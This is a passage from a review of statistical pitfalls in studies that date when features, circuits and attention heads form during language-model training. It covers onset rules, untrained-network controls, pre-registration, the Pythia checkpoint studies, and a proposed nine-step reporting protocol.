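Carriers change continually, so fewer remain after a longer gap between checkpoints. The median kept fraction was 0.73 when the partner checkpoint had about 1.2 to 1.35 times as many tokens, and 0.61 when it had about 1.65 to 2.1 times as many. The cut-off of 0.70 lies between these medians. Near the end of training, only close partners were available, so the kept fraction rose. At a single checkpoint, one construct scored 0.611 with a partner at 1.56 times the tokens and 0.717 with a partner at 1.25 times, so it counted as unsettled in the first comparison and settled in the second.

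The requirement to stay above the cut-off did not prevent this, because the last point in a series has no later points that could violate it. Another version of the rule, with partners a fixed number of steps away, failed in the same way, dating 13 constructs, all at the checkpoint with the closest partner in the late part of the series. The grid of cut-offs could not fix this either, because every cut-off used the same shrinking gaps.

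Wilam also applied the rule to 24 checkpoints from an annealing branch, a side run in which the learning rate decays. The branch starts from the main run at 1.57 trillion tokens and ends at 1.67 trillion, so every partner is close. Nearly all the kept fractions were above 0.70 from the start, and by the rule all 169 constructs counted as settled at the first checkpoint.

| What went wrong | Correction |
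|---|---|
| Some series were above the cut-off from the start | At least one checkpoint must be below the cut-off before the crossing |
| The last point had nothing after it | At least two checkpoints must follow, and a crossing in the last two gives no verdict |
| Partners became closer near the end | The kept fraction must stay above the cut-off at every available distance, in four ranges |
| The date depended on how partners were chosen | Both versions of the rule must agree |

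With partners chosen by token ratio, the corrected rule gives none of the 169 constructs a settling date. Ten crossed the cut-off only temporarily, and the other 159 had no confirmed date before the record ended. The fixed-step version still gives dates for 13 constructs, but the two versions agree on none. The count was also zero with five other definitions of the carriers, such as the top 1% of neurons.

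Wilam found two more mistakes that could have become training stories. The code measured the size of each construct's response in standardised units, although the plan called for raw units. The standardised response grew for 144 constructs, but the raw response shrank for 148. An early draft also divided the carriers' change over long gaps by the number of steps, and so reported a roughly constant rate of change. Comparisons over equal gaps showed the change slowing down.

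#### Could the corrected rule find anything?

A rule with this many conditions might return zero whatever the data. To check, Wilam injected artificial settings, some abrupt and some gradual, into the measured series at five dates, with noise taken from other constructs. Each combination had 338 trials.

| Injected change | Share that the rule detected |
|---|---|
| Abrupt, from 84 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens | 99.1–99.4% |
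| Gradual, up to 500 billion tokens | 99.4–100% |
| Gradual, at 1 or 1.5 trillion tokens | 0% |
| None | 0 of 338 |

The zero is therefore evidence against abrupt settling at any of the tested dates and against gradual settling in the first quarter of training. It is no evidence for or against later gradual settling, which would still have been under way when the record ended. The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it looks, because Wilam had corrected the rule on these same series and it already dated none of them.

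A measurement that doesn't use a settling rule gives better evidence that the carriers kept changing. At the end of training, the change over 20,000 to 30,000 steps was still about twice what noise alone would produce.

Wilam could measure performance on 16 constructs whose grammar constrains what comes next, such as the colon that must follow `for x in y`. The loss at these positions had mostly stopped falling by 84 billion tokens, or 4% of training. Yet disabling the neurons that were carriers at the time did more damage as training went on. It raised the loss by 0.06 nats more than disabling random neurons at the first checkpoint, 0.25 more at 84 billion tokens and 0.40 more at the end. Only 14% of the carriers identified at 84 billion tokens were still carriers at the end of training. Disabling that earlier set in the final model raised the loss by 0.14 nats more than disabling random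 neurons, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.42, so those neurons may have mattered no more than random ones.

A researcher who dated "the `for` neurons" to 84 billion tokens would be describing a group of neurons that mostly no longer carried `for`. However, 57% of the neurons that left a construct's carrier set later returned, against 17% of comparable neurons outside the set.

#### What pre-registration did

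Wilam pre-registered the study's hypothesis and predictions, but not the rule behind the final count. Wilam changed that rule in four dated steps after seeing results, and discloses this. The first rule was written before the data came in, but it was still invalid because it compared late checkpoints over shorter gaps than early ones.

The record let readers see the original rule, the false dates and the reason for each change. Without it, nobody could tell the corrected rule from one that a researcher had adjusted until it gave the desired answer. Wilam had predicted that the carriers would settle, and the corrections removed the dates that seemed to confirm this, which is also reassuring. Most of the nine predictions then became untestable because they needed settling dates.

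Wilam could probably have caught the error before looking at any real results by applying the original rule to artificial constructs that drift at a steady rate, with the same checkpoint spacing. The dates would have bunched near the end.

### Departures from the plan

In *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*, Opus and Lu (2026) judged their own departures from their plan more severely. They trained 64 small networks, most of them on addition modulo 113, to see whether the solutions of independently trained networks become more or less alike when the networks grok. They planned to match the hidden units of each pair of networks, measure how far their weights agreed, and compare the distribution of agreement before and after grokking using a dip test, a test for more than one peak.

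Opus and Lu's plan required 32-bit and 64-bit calculations of the agreement to match within one part in a million, and every pair in the main analysis failed. The limit was unrealistic, since ordinary rounding in a sum over 227,313 weights could produce an error about 57 times larger. They devised a more sensible check, which the data passed. The version history shows that they registered the plan at 18:15 on 22 August, had the results by 02:59 the next morning, and added the new check at 06:54. They therefore kept the registered outcome as "undetermined" and called everything that depended on the new check exploratory.

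An audit then found a more serious fault in the code that lined up two networks. It reordered the weights but not the matching bias terms, so the reordered network no longer computed the same function. The original test had missed this because it used the same faulty code to scramble and restore a network. The paper lists seven departures from the plan, including controls that Opus and Lu never ran.

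They had also postponed the planned check of statistical power until after the analysis, and in that check the dip test detected none of the simulated changes. Its 95% interval for the real change, −0.017 to 0.034, includes zero, but a test with no power would probably produce such an interval whether or not anything had changed. The spread of the agreement scores had grown by a factor of 5.6, although the faulty alignment affects that figure too. Wilam's result of zero is much more informative because the injected settlings showed which changes the rule could detect.

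#### Separate data for choosing and testing

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, divided the data to allow for mistakes. The study tests whether a model's explanation of an answer draws on what caused the answer. In the experiments, a sentence in the prompt saying that an expert chose a particular wrong option raised the rate of that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points in the three main models. Eftekharizadeh found a direction in the activations that represents the expert's choice, edited the activations along it, and measured how this changed the model's next-word probabilities at the start of its explanation.

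A hash of each question's identifier assigned it to one of three sets. Eftekharizadeh built the methods on the development set, settled the remaining choices on the selection set, and analysed each model's test set once. Eftekharizadeh picked the layer where the direction best predicted the expert's choice, regardless of whether editing it had any effect. Picking the layer with the largest effect would have been another uncorrected search.

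At least one effect found on the selection set did not replicate on the test set. In Llama-3.2-1B, erasing the direction had an effect of 0.0018 on the selection set, with an interval from 0.0003 to 0.0035, on a scale where 1 matches the effect of changing the expert's choice in the prompt. On the test set, the effect was −0.0006, with an interval from −0.0013 to 0.0001. Without a separate test set, the first figure could have been reported as a small but significant effect.

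Eftekharizadeh had also decided in advance that a model would pass only if a control direction produced clearly less than half the effect of the real one. Llama-3.2-3B failed. The real direction had a larger effect than a random direction, but a direction fitted to shuffled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of the real direction's effect. Llama-3.2-1B passed on a different kind of edit, but a separate check showed that the real edits were roughly three to twelve times larger than the control edits, which could explain the result. The study reports both the pass and this problem, and leaves the standard unchanged.

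Development data let a researcher find faulty code and unrealistic limits before they affect the final result. Opus and Lu could not do this once they had their only results. But holding out test sentences would not have helped Wilam's first rule, because the shrinking gaps affected every prompt in the run. Testing a dating rule on fresh data requires another training run. This is possible for small models because PolyPythias has ten runs at each size. A researcher could develop the rule on three of them, fix it, and apply it once to the other seven.

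## Which training stories have survived such checks?

The fine-tuning signature held up in all 20 later reruns. Some claims about pretraining have also held up well, with good examples in four studies from 2026. None of these studies rules out all three errors, and some claims are much better supported than others within the same study.

### Word categories in the output matrix

To predict the next token, a language model multiplies its final activations by the unembedding matrix, which has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied when tokens with related meanings develop similar rows. It took its categories from WordNet, a database that sorts English words into broad groups such as nouns for animals, and used the 35 groups with at least 20 whole-word tokens.

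For each category, they fitted a linear probe to two-thirds of the rows and tested whether it could identify the category's tokens in the remaining third. They repeated this at 32 checkpoints of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, using the same split each time. They scored the probes by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on tokens inside the category and on tokens outside it, so guessing gives 0.5.

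The median score was 0.499 at step 0 and 0.874 at the end of training. The untrained score is close to chance because the probe can't use word identity. In the earlier experiments on random networks, the same words occurred in training and test sentences. Here, each token has a single row, so the random row of a test token was not in the probe's training data.

A category's onset was the first of three consecutive checkpoints with a score of at least 0.55 and at least 0.05 above the category's score at step 0. All 35 categories had an onset by step 1,000, 19 of them at step 256. The early rise doesn't depend on this rule, since 33 categories made their largest gain between neighbouring checkpoints from step 128 to step 1,000. If the largest gains were spread at random across the intervals between checkpoints, about three or four would fall in that range.

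He and colleagues computed two nulls at each checkpoint. One replaced the category with random tokens of similar frequency, length and type, and the other shuffled the labels among such tokens. By step 512, 33 categories scored above the 95th percentile of both nulls, and by step 1,000 all 35 did. Each null had only 20 draws, so the result for any one category is weak, but only two or three of the 35 should pass a null by chance. The median score at step 512 was also 0.17 above the median threshold.

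The 19 onsets at step 256 are less secure, because the onset rule compares each category only with its own score at step 0. A third control, which used only surface properties of the tokens such as length and capitalisation, predicted some categories well early in training. The median score from the full rows stayed above this control only from step 512 onward, so step 512 is a safer date for the start of organisation by meaning.

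Some categories were also very small. The relations category had 24 tokens, which leaves about eight for testing. Classifying one more of those eight correctly raises balanced accuracy by about 6 points, more than the 5-point margin in the onset rule. Requiring three checkpoints in a row helps less than three independent tests would, because all three use the same test tokens.

The relations category turned out to be spurious for another reason. In the original split, 37% of the category tokens in the test sets had another form of the same word in the training set, such as "Dog" and "dog". When the researchers kept all forms of a word together, the score for relations stayed at 0.500 throughout training. The nulls were unlikely to reveal this because random sets of tokens rarely contain several forms of one word. The other 34 categories still had onsets by step 1,000.

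Pythia-1B gave similar results, with onsets from step 128 to step 2,000 and a median of 512, but the researchers did not run the nulls or the surface-property control on it. They also had only one training run of each model. This analysis needs only saved weights, so repeating it on the PolyPythias seeds would take little computation.

Another finding in the study depended heavily on the choice of checkpoints. He and colleagues fitted a sparse dictionary, similar to a sparse autoencoder, to the unembedding rows at all 32 checkpoints together. In Pythia-1B, 24.1% of the dictionary's features were strong early and then faded, but the share was 0.02% in a new dictionary fitted to checkpoints from step 256 onwards. A researcher with only the first dictionary might have reported that about a quarter of the model's output features are temporary.

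### Does the internal change come first?

Many training stories claim that a change inside a model precedes an improvement in its behaviour. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) has the strongest record, with the internal change coming first in all 54 cases.

Billa trained transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks at once, including copying, sorting and multiplication. For each task, Billa collected final-layer activations on 200 examples and computed RankMe, which is roughly the number of directions in which the activations vary. (RankMe uses the same formula as Xu's PR, but without squaring the singular values.) RankMe fell sharply in the first 200 to 1,000 steps and later recovered. On the three tasks that Billa classed as hard (addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication), RankMe always reached its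 minimum before the model reached 50% accuracy.

Billa found the same order with accuracy cut-offs from 0.3 to 0.7, and with accuracy required to stay above the cut-off for three, five or ten checkpoints. The 54 cases cover three tasks at six sizes with three seeds each, but they come from only 18 training runs because each network learned all the tasks together. Billa similarly counts the main experiment's 144 combinations of task, difficulty and size as about 48 independent observations.

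A bigger problem is that the collapse was almost guaranteed to come before the hard tasks were learned. Billa classed tasks as hard because the models learned them late. The collapse happened within about 1,000 steps on every task, and the earliest date for a hard task in the paper's main table is step 2,600, so any event in the first 1,000 steps would come first. The learning rate finished its initial increase at step 1,000, and every model could copy five tokens by step 700. By the same standard, both events would count as perfect precursors of multiplication. Changing the accuracy cut-off is also a weak test of the claim when the gap is thousands of steps long.

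A useful precursor should be absent, or at least different, when the ability never develops. Billa's results for Pythia suggest that the collapse happens in much the same way regardless. On a logical deduction task, RankMe fell to its minimum at step 32 in both the 410-million and the 2.8-billion-parameter models. The larger model reached 50% accuracy by the end of training, but the smaller one peaked at 28% and then fell to 4%. Billa reports a lead of about 49,000 steps for the larger model, after screening seven more benchmarks for one that the model learned late. Any early event would have had a similar lead. RankMe also failed to predict which of the hard tasks a model would learn first.

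The order depends on what counts as learning, too. Billa tried dating each task by the log-probability of the correct answer. With the onset at a quarter of the total rise, the collapse came first in none of the hard-task cases. With the onset at half, it came first in all of them for the smallest model but in only 22% for the 85-million-parameter model. Billa's reply is that accuracy at these points is at most about 15%, so the model can't yet do the task. That is a fair reason to prefer accuracy, but it limits the claim: the collapse comes before the model is good at the task, and may come after it has started learning. (The same comparison gives 89% instead of 100% for two of the larger models even when accuracy sets the date, probably because it includes the easiest versions of the hard tasks.)

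The collapse is much better supported than its value as a warning sign. It occurred on all eight tasks at all six sizes, and in three Pythia models. For modular arithmetic, the minimum was close to two dimensions across a 370-fold range of model sizes. Billa's causal test was inconclusive because freezing a layer during the collapse had effects that varied by seed. Billa also found that probes could read correct answers before the models could produce them, but some of these probes do well even with random weights, so their scores need to be compared with those at step 0.

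He and colleagues tested a claim about order that could more easily have failed. They gave Pythia models phrases such as "The judge by the street" and checked whether the model preferred "appears" or "appear". They also fitted a probe to read from the final activations whether the subject was singular or plural. These are the results for 2,000 phrases:

| Pythia model | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Model's choice, step 512 | Model's choice, step 2,000 |
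|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.90 |

On agreement, the probe was near chance before training and near perfect at step 512, when the model itself was still near chance. On a test of "herself" and "himself", by contrast, the probe and the model improved at about the same time, so the method doesn't always show the probe improving first. The probe's lead on agreement may be short, because the models had improved by the next checkpoint, at step 1,000.

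Another result in the same study is less convincing when compared with the untrained control. On sentences like the earlier one about Anna, Tom and the keys, a probe on the 6.9-billion-parameter model also reached a high score before the model answered correctly. But the probe already scored 0.928 on the untrained model at step 0, so training can't explain most of that early lead.

One reason a probe can have a real lead over the model's output is that the unembedding matrix is still changing. The activations may separate singular from plural before the matrix's rows for "appears" and "appear" can use the difference. He et al. tested this by training 31-million-parameter models, varying only the unembedding matrix's learning rate. On a test of predicting how common the next word would be, the early gap between probe and output was larger when the matrix learned more slowly. They trained only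 one model per setting, but the result suggests that an onset measured from a model's answers depends partly on how fast its output layer learns.

### From previous-token heads to a forecast

Induction heads rely on earlier heads that attend to the previous token. In *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, Li (2026) tracked these previous-token heads and a possible signature of them in the weights through 22 checkpoints each of the 160-million and 410-million-parameter Pythia models.

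Before normalisation, the attention score between positions *i* and *j* is *x*ᵢᵀ*Mx*ⱼ, where *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ are the activations at the two positions and *M* is a product of two learned matrices. If *M* is symmetric, swapping the two activation vectors doesn't change the score. Li measured departures from symmetry with

*D* = Σ|Im λ| / Σ|λ|,

where the λ are the eigenvalues of *M*, which can be complex numbers, and Im λ is the imaginary part. A symmetric matrix gives 0, but a random one gives about 0.61, so an untrained head already looks strongly directional. Li therefore compared heads with a random-matrix null. At step 0, the heads in both models matched it, with a median of 0.61, and attention to the previous token was only 0.01.

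In both models, the previous-token score rose from 0.37 at step 512 to 0.95 at step 1,000. This increase is far larger than the untrained score, and every cut-off from 0.38 to 0.95 selects the same checkpoint, step 1,000. Exactly when the rise happened between those two steps is unknown. The two models saw the same data in the same order, so they are not fully independent replications, but Trott found broadly similar timing in other Pythia seeds.

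One of three questions Li wrote down before downloading any checkpoints was whether the weights can be used to predict which head will become the previous-token head. The answer was no. Li used a second measure, of how far a head relies on Pythia's encoding of position to tell earlier tokens from later ones. The eventual previous-token head ranked in the bottom 4% of heads on this measure at step 512 and in the top 10% at step 1,000. As far as the checkpoints can show, this signature appeared at the same time as the behaviour. The median *D* of all the heads fell well below the random value only later in training.

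Li also trained small two-layer models from scratch, with five seeds for each condition, and penalised the part of the weights that carries the positional signature. Previous-token heads still formed, but took about 1.4 times as long. These heads can therefore form without the signature, which is a common by-product of how they form.

Previous-token heads can still help predict when induction heads will appear, and Dong (2026) used them this way in *The Kinetics of Training*. For each type of head, Dong took the best-scoring head at each checkpoint and recorded when its score first crossed 0.5, interpolating between checkpoints on a logarithmic scale. In five Pythia models, the crossing time for induction heads was about 1.241 times that for previous-token heads. Dong then applied this ratio, unchanged, to six more models.

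All six forecasts had errors within the preregistered limit of 25%, and the median error was 5.0%. Other thresholds and interpolation methods gave median errors between 4.4% and 13.0%. As a placebo, Dong made forecasts from 200 randomly chosen heads. These forecasts had an error of 42.5%, compared with 8.7% for the previous-token head. In OLMo-1B, which has a different architecture and training data, the measured ratio was 1.244.

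This is the only one of the four studies that predicted when a change would occur before measuring it, and the forecasts could have failed. All six were correct, but they were easier than that result suggests. Five of the six models are variants of Pythia models trained on the same collection of text with duplicates removed. Only Pythia-1B was a size outside the range used to fit the ratio. For the other five, a demanding baseline would be to assume, without looking inside the variant, that it develops induction heads at the same step as the original model of its size. Random heads are a much weaker baseline, because most of them have no particular reason to change at that time.

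The sparse checkpoints also make the 25% limit fairly generous. For example, interpolating between Li's scores of 0.37 and 0.95 puts the previous-token date at about step 595, so the forecast for induction is step 738, though Dong's scores may differ. The error would be at most 25% for any true date from about step 590 to step 984, which covers nearly all the remaining time before the next checkpoint, at step 1,000. Xu's Pythia-1B measurements, in which one head was already highly selective for induction at step 1,000, suggest that some induction dates fall in this gap. The median error of 5.0% is better evidence than the six successes, but it too compares one interpolated date with another.

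Interpolation also needs the score at the later checkpoint, by which time the induction heads may already have formed. Dong's second method avoids this by using a single attention score from step 512, when induction was still at its baseline in every model. Its six forecasts were also within 25%, with a median error of 12.8%. It is less accurate than interpolation but closer to what a researcher would need during a training run.

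Dong could also control the timing. In continued training of Pythia models, induction heads appeared in all ten runs where Dong raised the share of repeated passages above a certain level, and in none of the twelve runs below it. This is good evidence that the data affect when induction heads form, but not that the previous-token head determines the timing. Dong tried four times to test whether weakening or strengthening that head shifts the timing in proportion, but other heads could do the same job, which confounded the results.

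### Comparing the evidence

| Claim | Effect against the null | Replication | Prediction before measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word categories are readable from Pythia's unembedding rows by step 1,000 | Median score 0.17 above the null threshold at step 512 | A second model size, without the nulls | None |
| A collapse in RankMe precedes success on hard tasks | No null for the order | 18 training runs, with three seeds per size | None |
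| Previous-token heads form in Pythia between steps 512 and 1,000 | Score of 0.95, against 0.01 at step 0 | Two sizes, plus Trott's seeds with a range up to step 2,000 | Questions registered, but no date predicted |
| Induction follows previous-token attention at a fixed ratio of steps | Error of 8.7%, against 42.5% for random heads | Six more Pythia models and one OLMo model | Six forecasts, all within 25% |

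The date for previous-token heads has the strongest support. The effect is very large and doesn't depend on a particular cut-off, and independent runs give similar dates. The word categories come next. Their nulls are good, but nobody has yet repeated the analysis on other training seeds. Dong's ratio has passed a kind of test the other claims haven't faced, although the six models used were too similar to the first five to show how widely it applies. Billa's claim has the most replications, but its 54 successes are the least informative because early events had to precede late ones.

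Several of these changes happen within the first 1,000 or so steps of Pythia's training. The similar timing is limited evidence because the models share a training recipe, their learning rate rises until step 1,430, and their public checkpoints are sparse at this stage. He and colleagues found that changes in the unembedding matrix were unusually concentrated between about steps 512 and 1,600 in three Pythia models (*p* between 0.005 and 0.04). Evidence from other model families is weaker. In OLMo-2-7B, the largest concentration came between steps 9,000 and 28,000, but it could easily have been chance (*p* = 0.12). OLMo-1B supports Dong's ratio but not a common time in training.

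Changing the training recipe can shift when features peak. In He and colleagues' 31-million-parameter models, the typical unembedding feature peaked at step 128 with the lowest learning rate for the unembedding matrix, step 64 with the standard rate, and step 32 with the highest. The final losses were nearly the same.

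## What should a checkpoint study report?

Suppose a researcher probes a model at 12 checkpoints, with 50 new test items each time, and defines onset as the first checkpoint where the probe gets at least 60% right. Guessing would get 50% right, but a probe on the untrained network already averages 55%, and training never changes that.

The number of correct answers at each checkpoint follows a binomial distribution, so the chance of reaching 60% is

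P(at least 30 of 50) = Σₖ₌₃₀⁵⁰ C(50, *k*) × 0.55ᵏ × 0.45⁵⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.286,

where C(50, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from 50. The chance that all 12 checkpoints stay below 60% is (1 − 0.286)¹², or about 0.018. The study will therefore find an onset about 98% of the time. In about 70% of such studies, the first checkpoint is below the cut-off and a later one reaches it, which looks just like learning.

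Most of the risk of a false onset comes from the small test set, and the missing control adds to it. Even if the untrained network had scored 50%, each checkpoint would reach 60% with probability 0.101, and the study would find a false onset 72% of the time. The highest of the 12 scores will be about 66% on average, so a researcher who sets the cut-off after seeing the curve can often choose one above 60% and still report an onset.

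| Test items per checkpoint | Onset rule | Chance of a false onset |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | One crossing | 98% |
| 50 | Three consecutive crossings | 17% |
| 1,000 | One crossing | 1% |

With 1,000 items, a single checkpoint reaches 60% with a probability of only about 0.0008.

These figures assume that errors at different checkpoints are independent, which is why the example uses new items each time. Most studies reuse their items. In the extreme case, the probe gives the same answers at every checkpoint, so either all 12 scores reach 60% or none do, and the chance of a false onset is 29% under both rules. That is far below the 98% for one crossing, but above the 17% for three, because the three crossings are no longer separate evidence. Real studies usually fall between full independence and this extreme.

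### A protocol in nine steps

| Step | What to print in the paper | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | The model, the number of runs, the property, and whether the claim is causal | Conclusions broader than the data |
| 2. Fix the score, test split and onset rule | The rule, the date it was written, and every later change | Thresholds chosen after seeing the curve |
| 3. Run several untrained controls | Each control's type, seed and score | Scores that don't come from training |
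| 4. Separate item-level from run-level uncertainty | The number of items and runs, with an interval or range for each | Small test sets, and single runs presented as typical |
| 5. Plot the raw curve | Trained and control scores at every checkpoint, before smoothing or subtraction | Trends that come from processing or from the control |
| 6. Sweep the threshold | The onset at each cut-off, including cut-offs that give none | Dates that depend on one cut-off |
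| 7. Give the onset as an interval | The last checkpoint before the crossing and the first after it | False precision from sparse checkpoints |
| 8. Inject a known effect | How often the rule finds it, how often it dates it correctly, and the false-alarm rate | Rules that can't find a real change, or that find one in anything |
| 9. Test on fresh data or another run | The result with the rule unchanged | Choices that fit only one dataset or run |

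The claim comes first because it determines what the other steps have to test. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) recommends that researchers making causal claims list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. For example, researchers who disable a head at step 2,000 may assume that other heads don't compensate. Lin and Liu found no section on such assumptions in ten interpretability papers they selected, or in a second audit of 30. The second audit adds little evidence because its coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section was unlikely to appear.

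Researchers should choose the cut-off and the size of the test set together, since a score close to a cut-off takes many items to judge. In their work on how many attention heads carry an answer, He and colleagues found that estimates from 100 prompts asserted false claims near the threshold 38% of the time. They also derived a minimum cost for avoiding this. Any procedure that asserts a false claim with probability at most α, and is certain to assert the true one eventually, needs on average at least

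log(1/α) / *D*\*

trials, where *D*\* is the information per trial that separates the truth from the closest case in which the claim is false. For a probe with true accuracy *p* and a cut-off *c*, this is

*D*\* = *p* log(*p*/*c*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *c*)).

With a cut-off of 0.60 and α = 0.05, showing that a probe exceeds the cut-off takes at least 570 items on average if its true accuracy is 0.65. If its true accuracy is 0.62, the minimum average rises to about 3,600.

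#### Controls and error bars

A checkpoint study should report a separate error bar for its untrained controls. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) compares language models with human brain responses and treats its untrained networks as a sample from a larger population. On one benchmark, models trained on stories beat untrained networks by 0.057, with an interval from 0.022 to 0.092, and beat models trained on code by 0.053, with an interval from 0.046 to 0.060. After correction for twelve tests, only the comparison with code was significant. The two gains are nearly equal, but the interval for the untrained comparison is five times as wide, probably because the study had few untrained networks and their scores varied. Treating their average score as an exact baseline would have hidden that uncertainty.

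*Real Data Closes Synthetic-to-Real Gap in Optical Chemical Structure Recognition* (2026), a study of models that read chemical diagrams, is a good example of step 4. It reports Wilson intervals and McNemar tests, and notes that the intervals account for the choice of test images but not the training seed. The study had only one run per configuration because each run took 9.5 to 37.9 hours of processor time, so it warns readers not to treat differences between configurations as averages over seeds.

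If a second run is too expensive, researchers can use the last checkpoints of the first to get a rough idea of how noisy a score is. Heineman and colleagues found that, across benchmarks, the variation among a run's final checkpoints correlated closely with the variation between initialisation seeds (*R*² = 0.82) and between data orders (*R*² = 0.86). This can help researchers choose a stable score, but it is less useful for dating an onset, because most onsets come early in training and a correlation across benchmarks doesn't measure how many steps the onset would move with another seed.

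*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) averaged scores over the second half of training because the differences between models on a grammar test were usually a few points, less than the variation between checkpoints of one run. It then varied the checkpoint where the average began. On practical tasks, the models with synthetic pre-training did better in 11 of 12 comparisons for every starting point.

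Relying on another language model's judgement adds noise to scores. For automated feature descriptions, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) recommends repeating the evaluation with new random draws and computing the intraclass correlation, which is near 1 if the same features score well each time and near 0 if the scores are mostly noise. It treats a value below 0.5 as a sign that the metric is unreliable. Running this check before plotting a training curve would show whether a change of a few points is worth interpreting.

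#### Sweeps, intervals and known effects

A threshold sweep should include the unfavourable results. Mahale chose boundaries between small and large circuits, then reported how often two analyses disagreed under other choices. The disagreement rate was 73% with the original boundaries, 74% when every boundary was halved and 72% when every boundary was doubled. Dividing the circuits into ten groups raised it to 77%, and leaving size out lowered it to 57%. The exact boundaries therefore mattered little, but including size mattered quite a lot. Mahale also reported how often the rule found no circuit for each metric. A checkpoint study should likewise report how often its rule finds no onset.

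The interval in step 7 can be wide. Stecher and colleagues had no checkpoint between steps 1,000 and 10,000, so the onset of a feature first seen at step 10,000 has an interval of 9,000 steps. Sometimes the interval has no lower end. In their study of word categories in the output matrix, He and colleagues fitted one dictionary to checkpoints from step 256 onwards, and 91% of its features were strongest at the first checkpoint, so those features could have peaked at any point up to step 256.

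Step 8 can show that a rule with few false alarms still gives poor dates. Suppose accuracy in the invented study really jumps from 55% to 65% at the seventh checkpoint and stays there. A rule that requires three consecutive crossings dates the change to the seventh checkpoint only 36% of the time with 50 new items per checkpoint, but more than 99% of the time with 1,000. With a small test set, the stricter rule prevents false alarms much better than it finds the date of a real change.

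For step 9, a researcher can often use the public Pythia seeds. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) used them to study how sudden gains in ability relate to learning particular attention patterns.

Completing all nine steps doesn't guarantee a sound result. Wilam's first settling rule, for example, was fixed in advance and came with a threshold sweep, but was still wrong. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and want the field to keep revising its guidelines as people find new faults.

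### What the checks cost

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a more general workflow for explanations of finished models. Researchers first choose which questions about the network an explanation should answer, which explanations they will consider, and how to measure errors. If *q* is one of the questions, the error of an explanation *e* is

*L*(*e*) = average over *q* of *D*(the network's answer to *q*, the answer that *e* predicts),

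where *D* now stands for the chosen measure of disagreement. For a linear probe, the questions are the labels of the test sentences, the possible explanations are linear classifiers, and *L* is the share of wrong labels. The researcher then does five things:

1. Report the error that remains under the best explanation. If it is large, none of the explanations considered is adequate.
2. Check whether other explanations do equally well, and report all of them if so.
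3. Give the uncertainty across seeds, datasets, checkpoints and analysis choices.
4. Compare the result with suitable nulls, such as random networks or shuffled labels.
5. State whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which alternatives remain.

The second item has no direct counterpart in the nine steps. It matters whenever a study dates "the circuit" for a behaviour that several circuits could produce. The workflow has no rule for assigning dates, so a checkpoint study also needs an onset interval and an injection test.

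The paper argues that these checks can take little compute. Methods applied after training require no retraining, and several nulls take one forward pass (a single run of the network on the inputs) or less. Error bars from resampling can reuse saved activations. Twenty random networks are enough to get a *p*-value just below 0.05.

This is realistic for linear probes. In the invented study, adding 20 untrained networks would raise the number of networks to run from 12 to 32, as long as every checkpoint can use the same fixed baseline. If each checkpoint needed its own 20 controls, the study would need 240 extra analyses. The estimate is too low for sparse autoencoders, because each random network needs a newly trained autoencoder, and Heap and colleagues trained theirs on at least 100 million tokens. The estimate also leaves out retraining the model, the check that takes the most compute.

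### Objections to the statistical approach

Some researchers would rather fix each method as its faults appear. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that many successful fixes, such as random baselines and cross-validation, are statistical remedies introduced one at a time. That is true of those fixes, but some faults need a different kind. Xu fixed undefined attention ratios by switching to 32-bit arithmetic, and a significance test would not have helped. Still, a better probe can't show how much an onset varies between training seeds.

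Mechanistic realists hold that a network implements one particular algorithm, which researchers can discover. The paper argues that even a realist needs evidence that singles out the right algorithm. This seems correct. Dating is also difficult, because even a real mechanism has no single formation date if it forms gradually, until someone decides how much of it must be in place.

#### Can simplicity decide?

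Another proposal is to choose the simplest explanation that fits. The paper tests this on a network with an input *X* that is 0 or 1. Two components, *A* and *B*, each copy *X*, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. A circuit with only *A* reproduces every output, as does one with only *B*. Swapping *A* and *B* leaves the network unchanged, so the two circuits are equally simple and we can't use simplicity to choose between them.

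An intervention can distinguish between the candidate circuits. If a researcher sets *A* to 1 while *X* is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only *B* predicts 0. The same test on *B* rules out the circuit with only *A*, so the correct explanation must include both *A* and *B*. The paper acknowledges that in a large network, researchers may not know which interventions would do this.

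A training history could provide more evidence in such a case. Suppose that *A* begins to copy *X* at step 1,000 and *B* at step 3,000, although the two are interchangeable in the finished network. A researcher who chose the circuit with only *B* would date the mechanism to step 3,000, even though the network had been giving the right output since step 1,000.

#### Is it enough for a method to be useful?

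The pragmatic view judges interpretability by its results on practical tasks. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about one research team's change of direction, describes a version that uses testable stand-in tasks for safety problems in current models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* answers that a usefulness score without a baseline or error bar can also mislead. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, add that success on a stand-in task supports wider use only if it rules out explanations that would work on that task but fail on the real problem. They cite sparse-autoencoder probes that stopped working when the data changed.

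These replies make a stronger case for error bars than for untrained controls. An engineer who uses an internal signal to predict which training runs will fail may not care whether training created the signal, but does need to know whether it works on new runs and beats a simple forecast. Dong's predictions of induction heads could be tested this way without settling what the previous-token heads cause.

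On a related view, explanations are descriptive statistics and involve no causal claims. The paper accepts this for observations, but not for claims that a component performs a particular step. A researcher who reports only that a score rose therefore doesn't need interventions.

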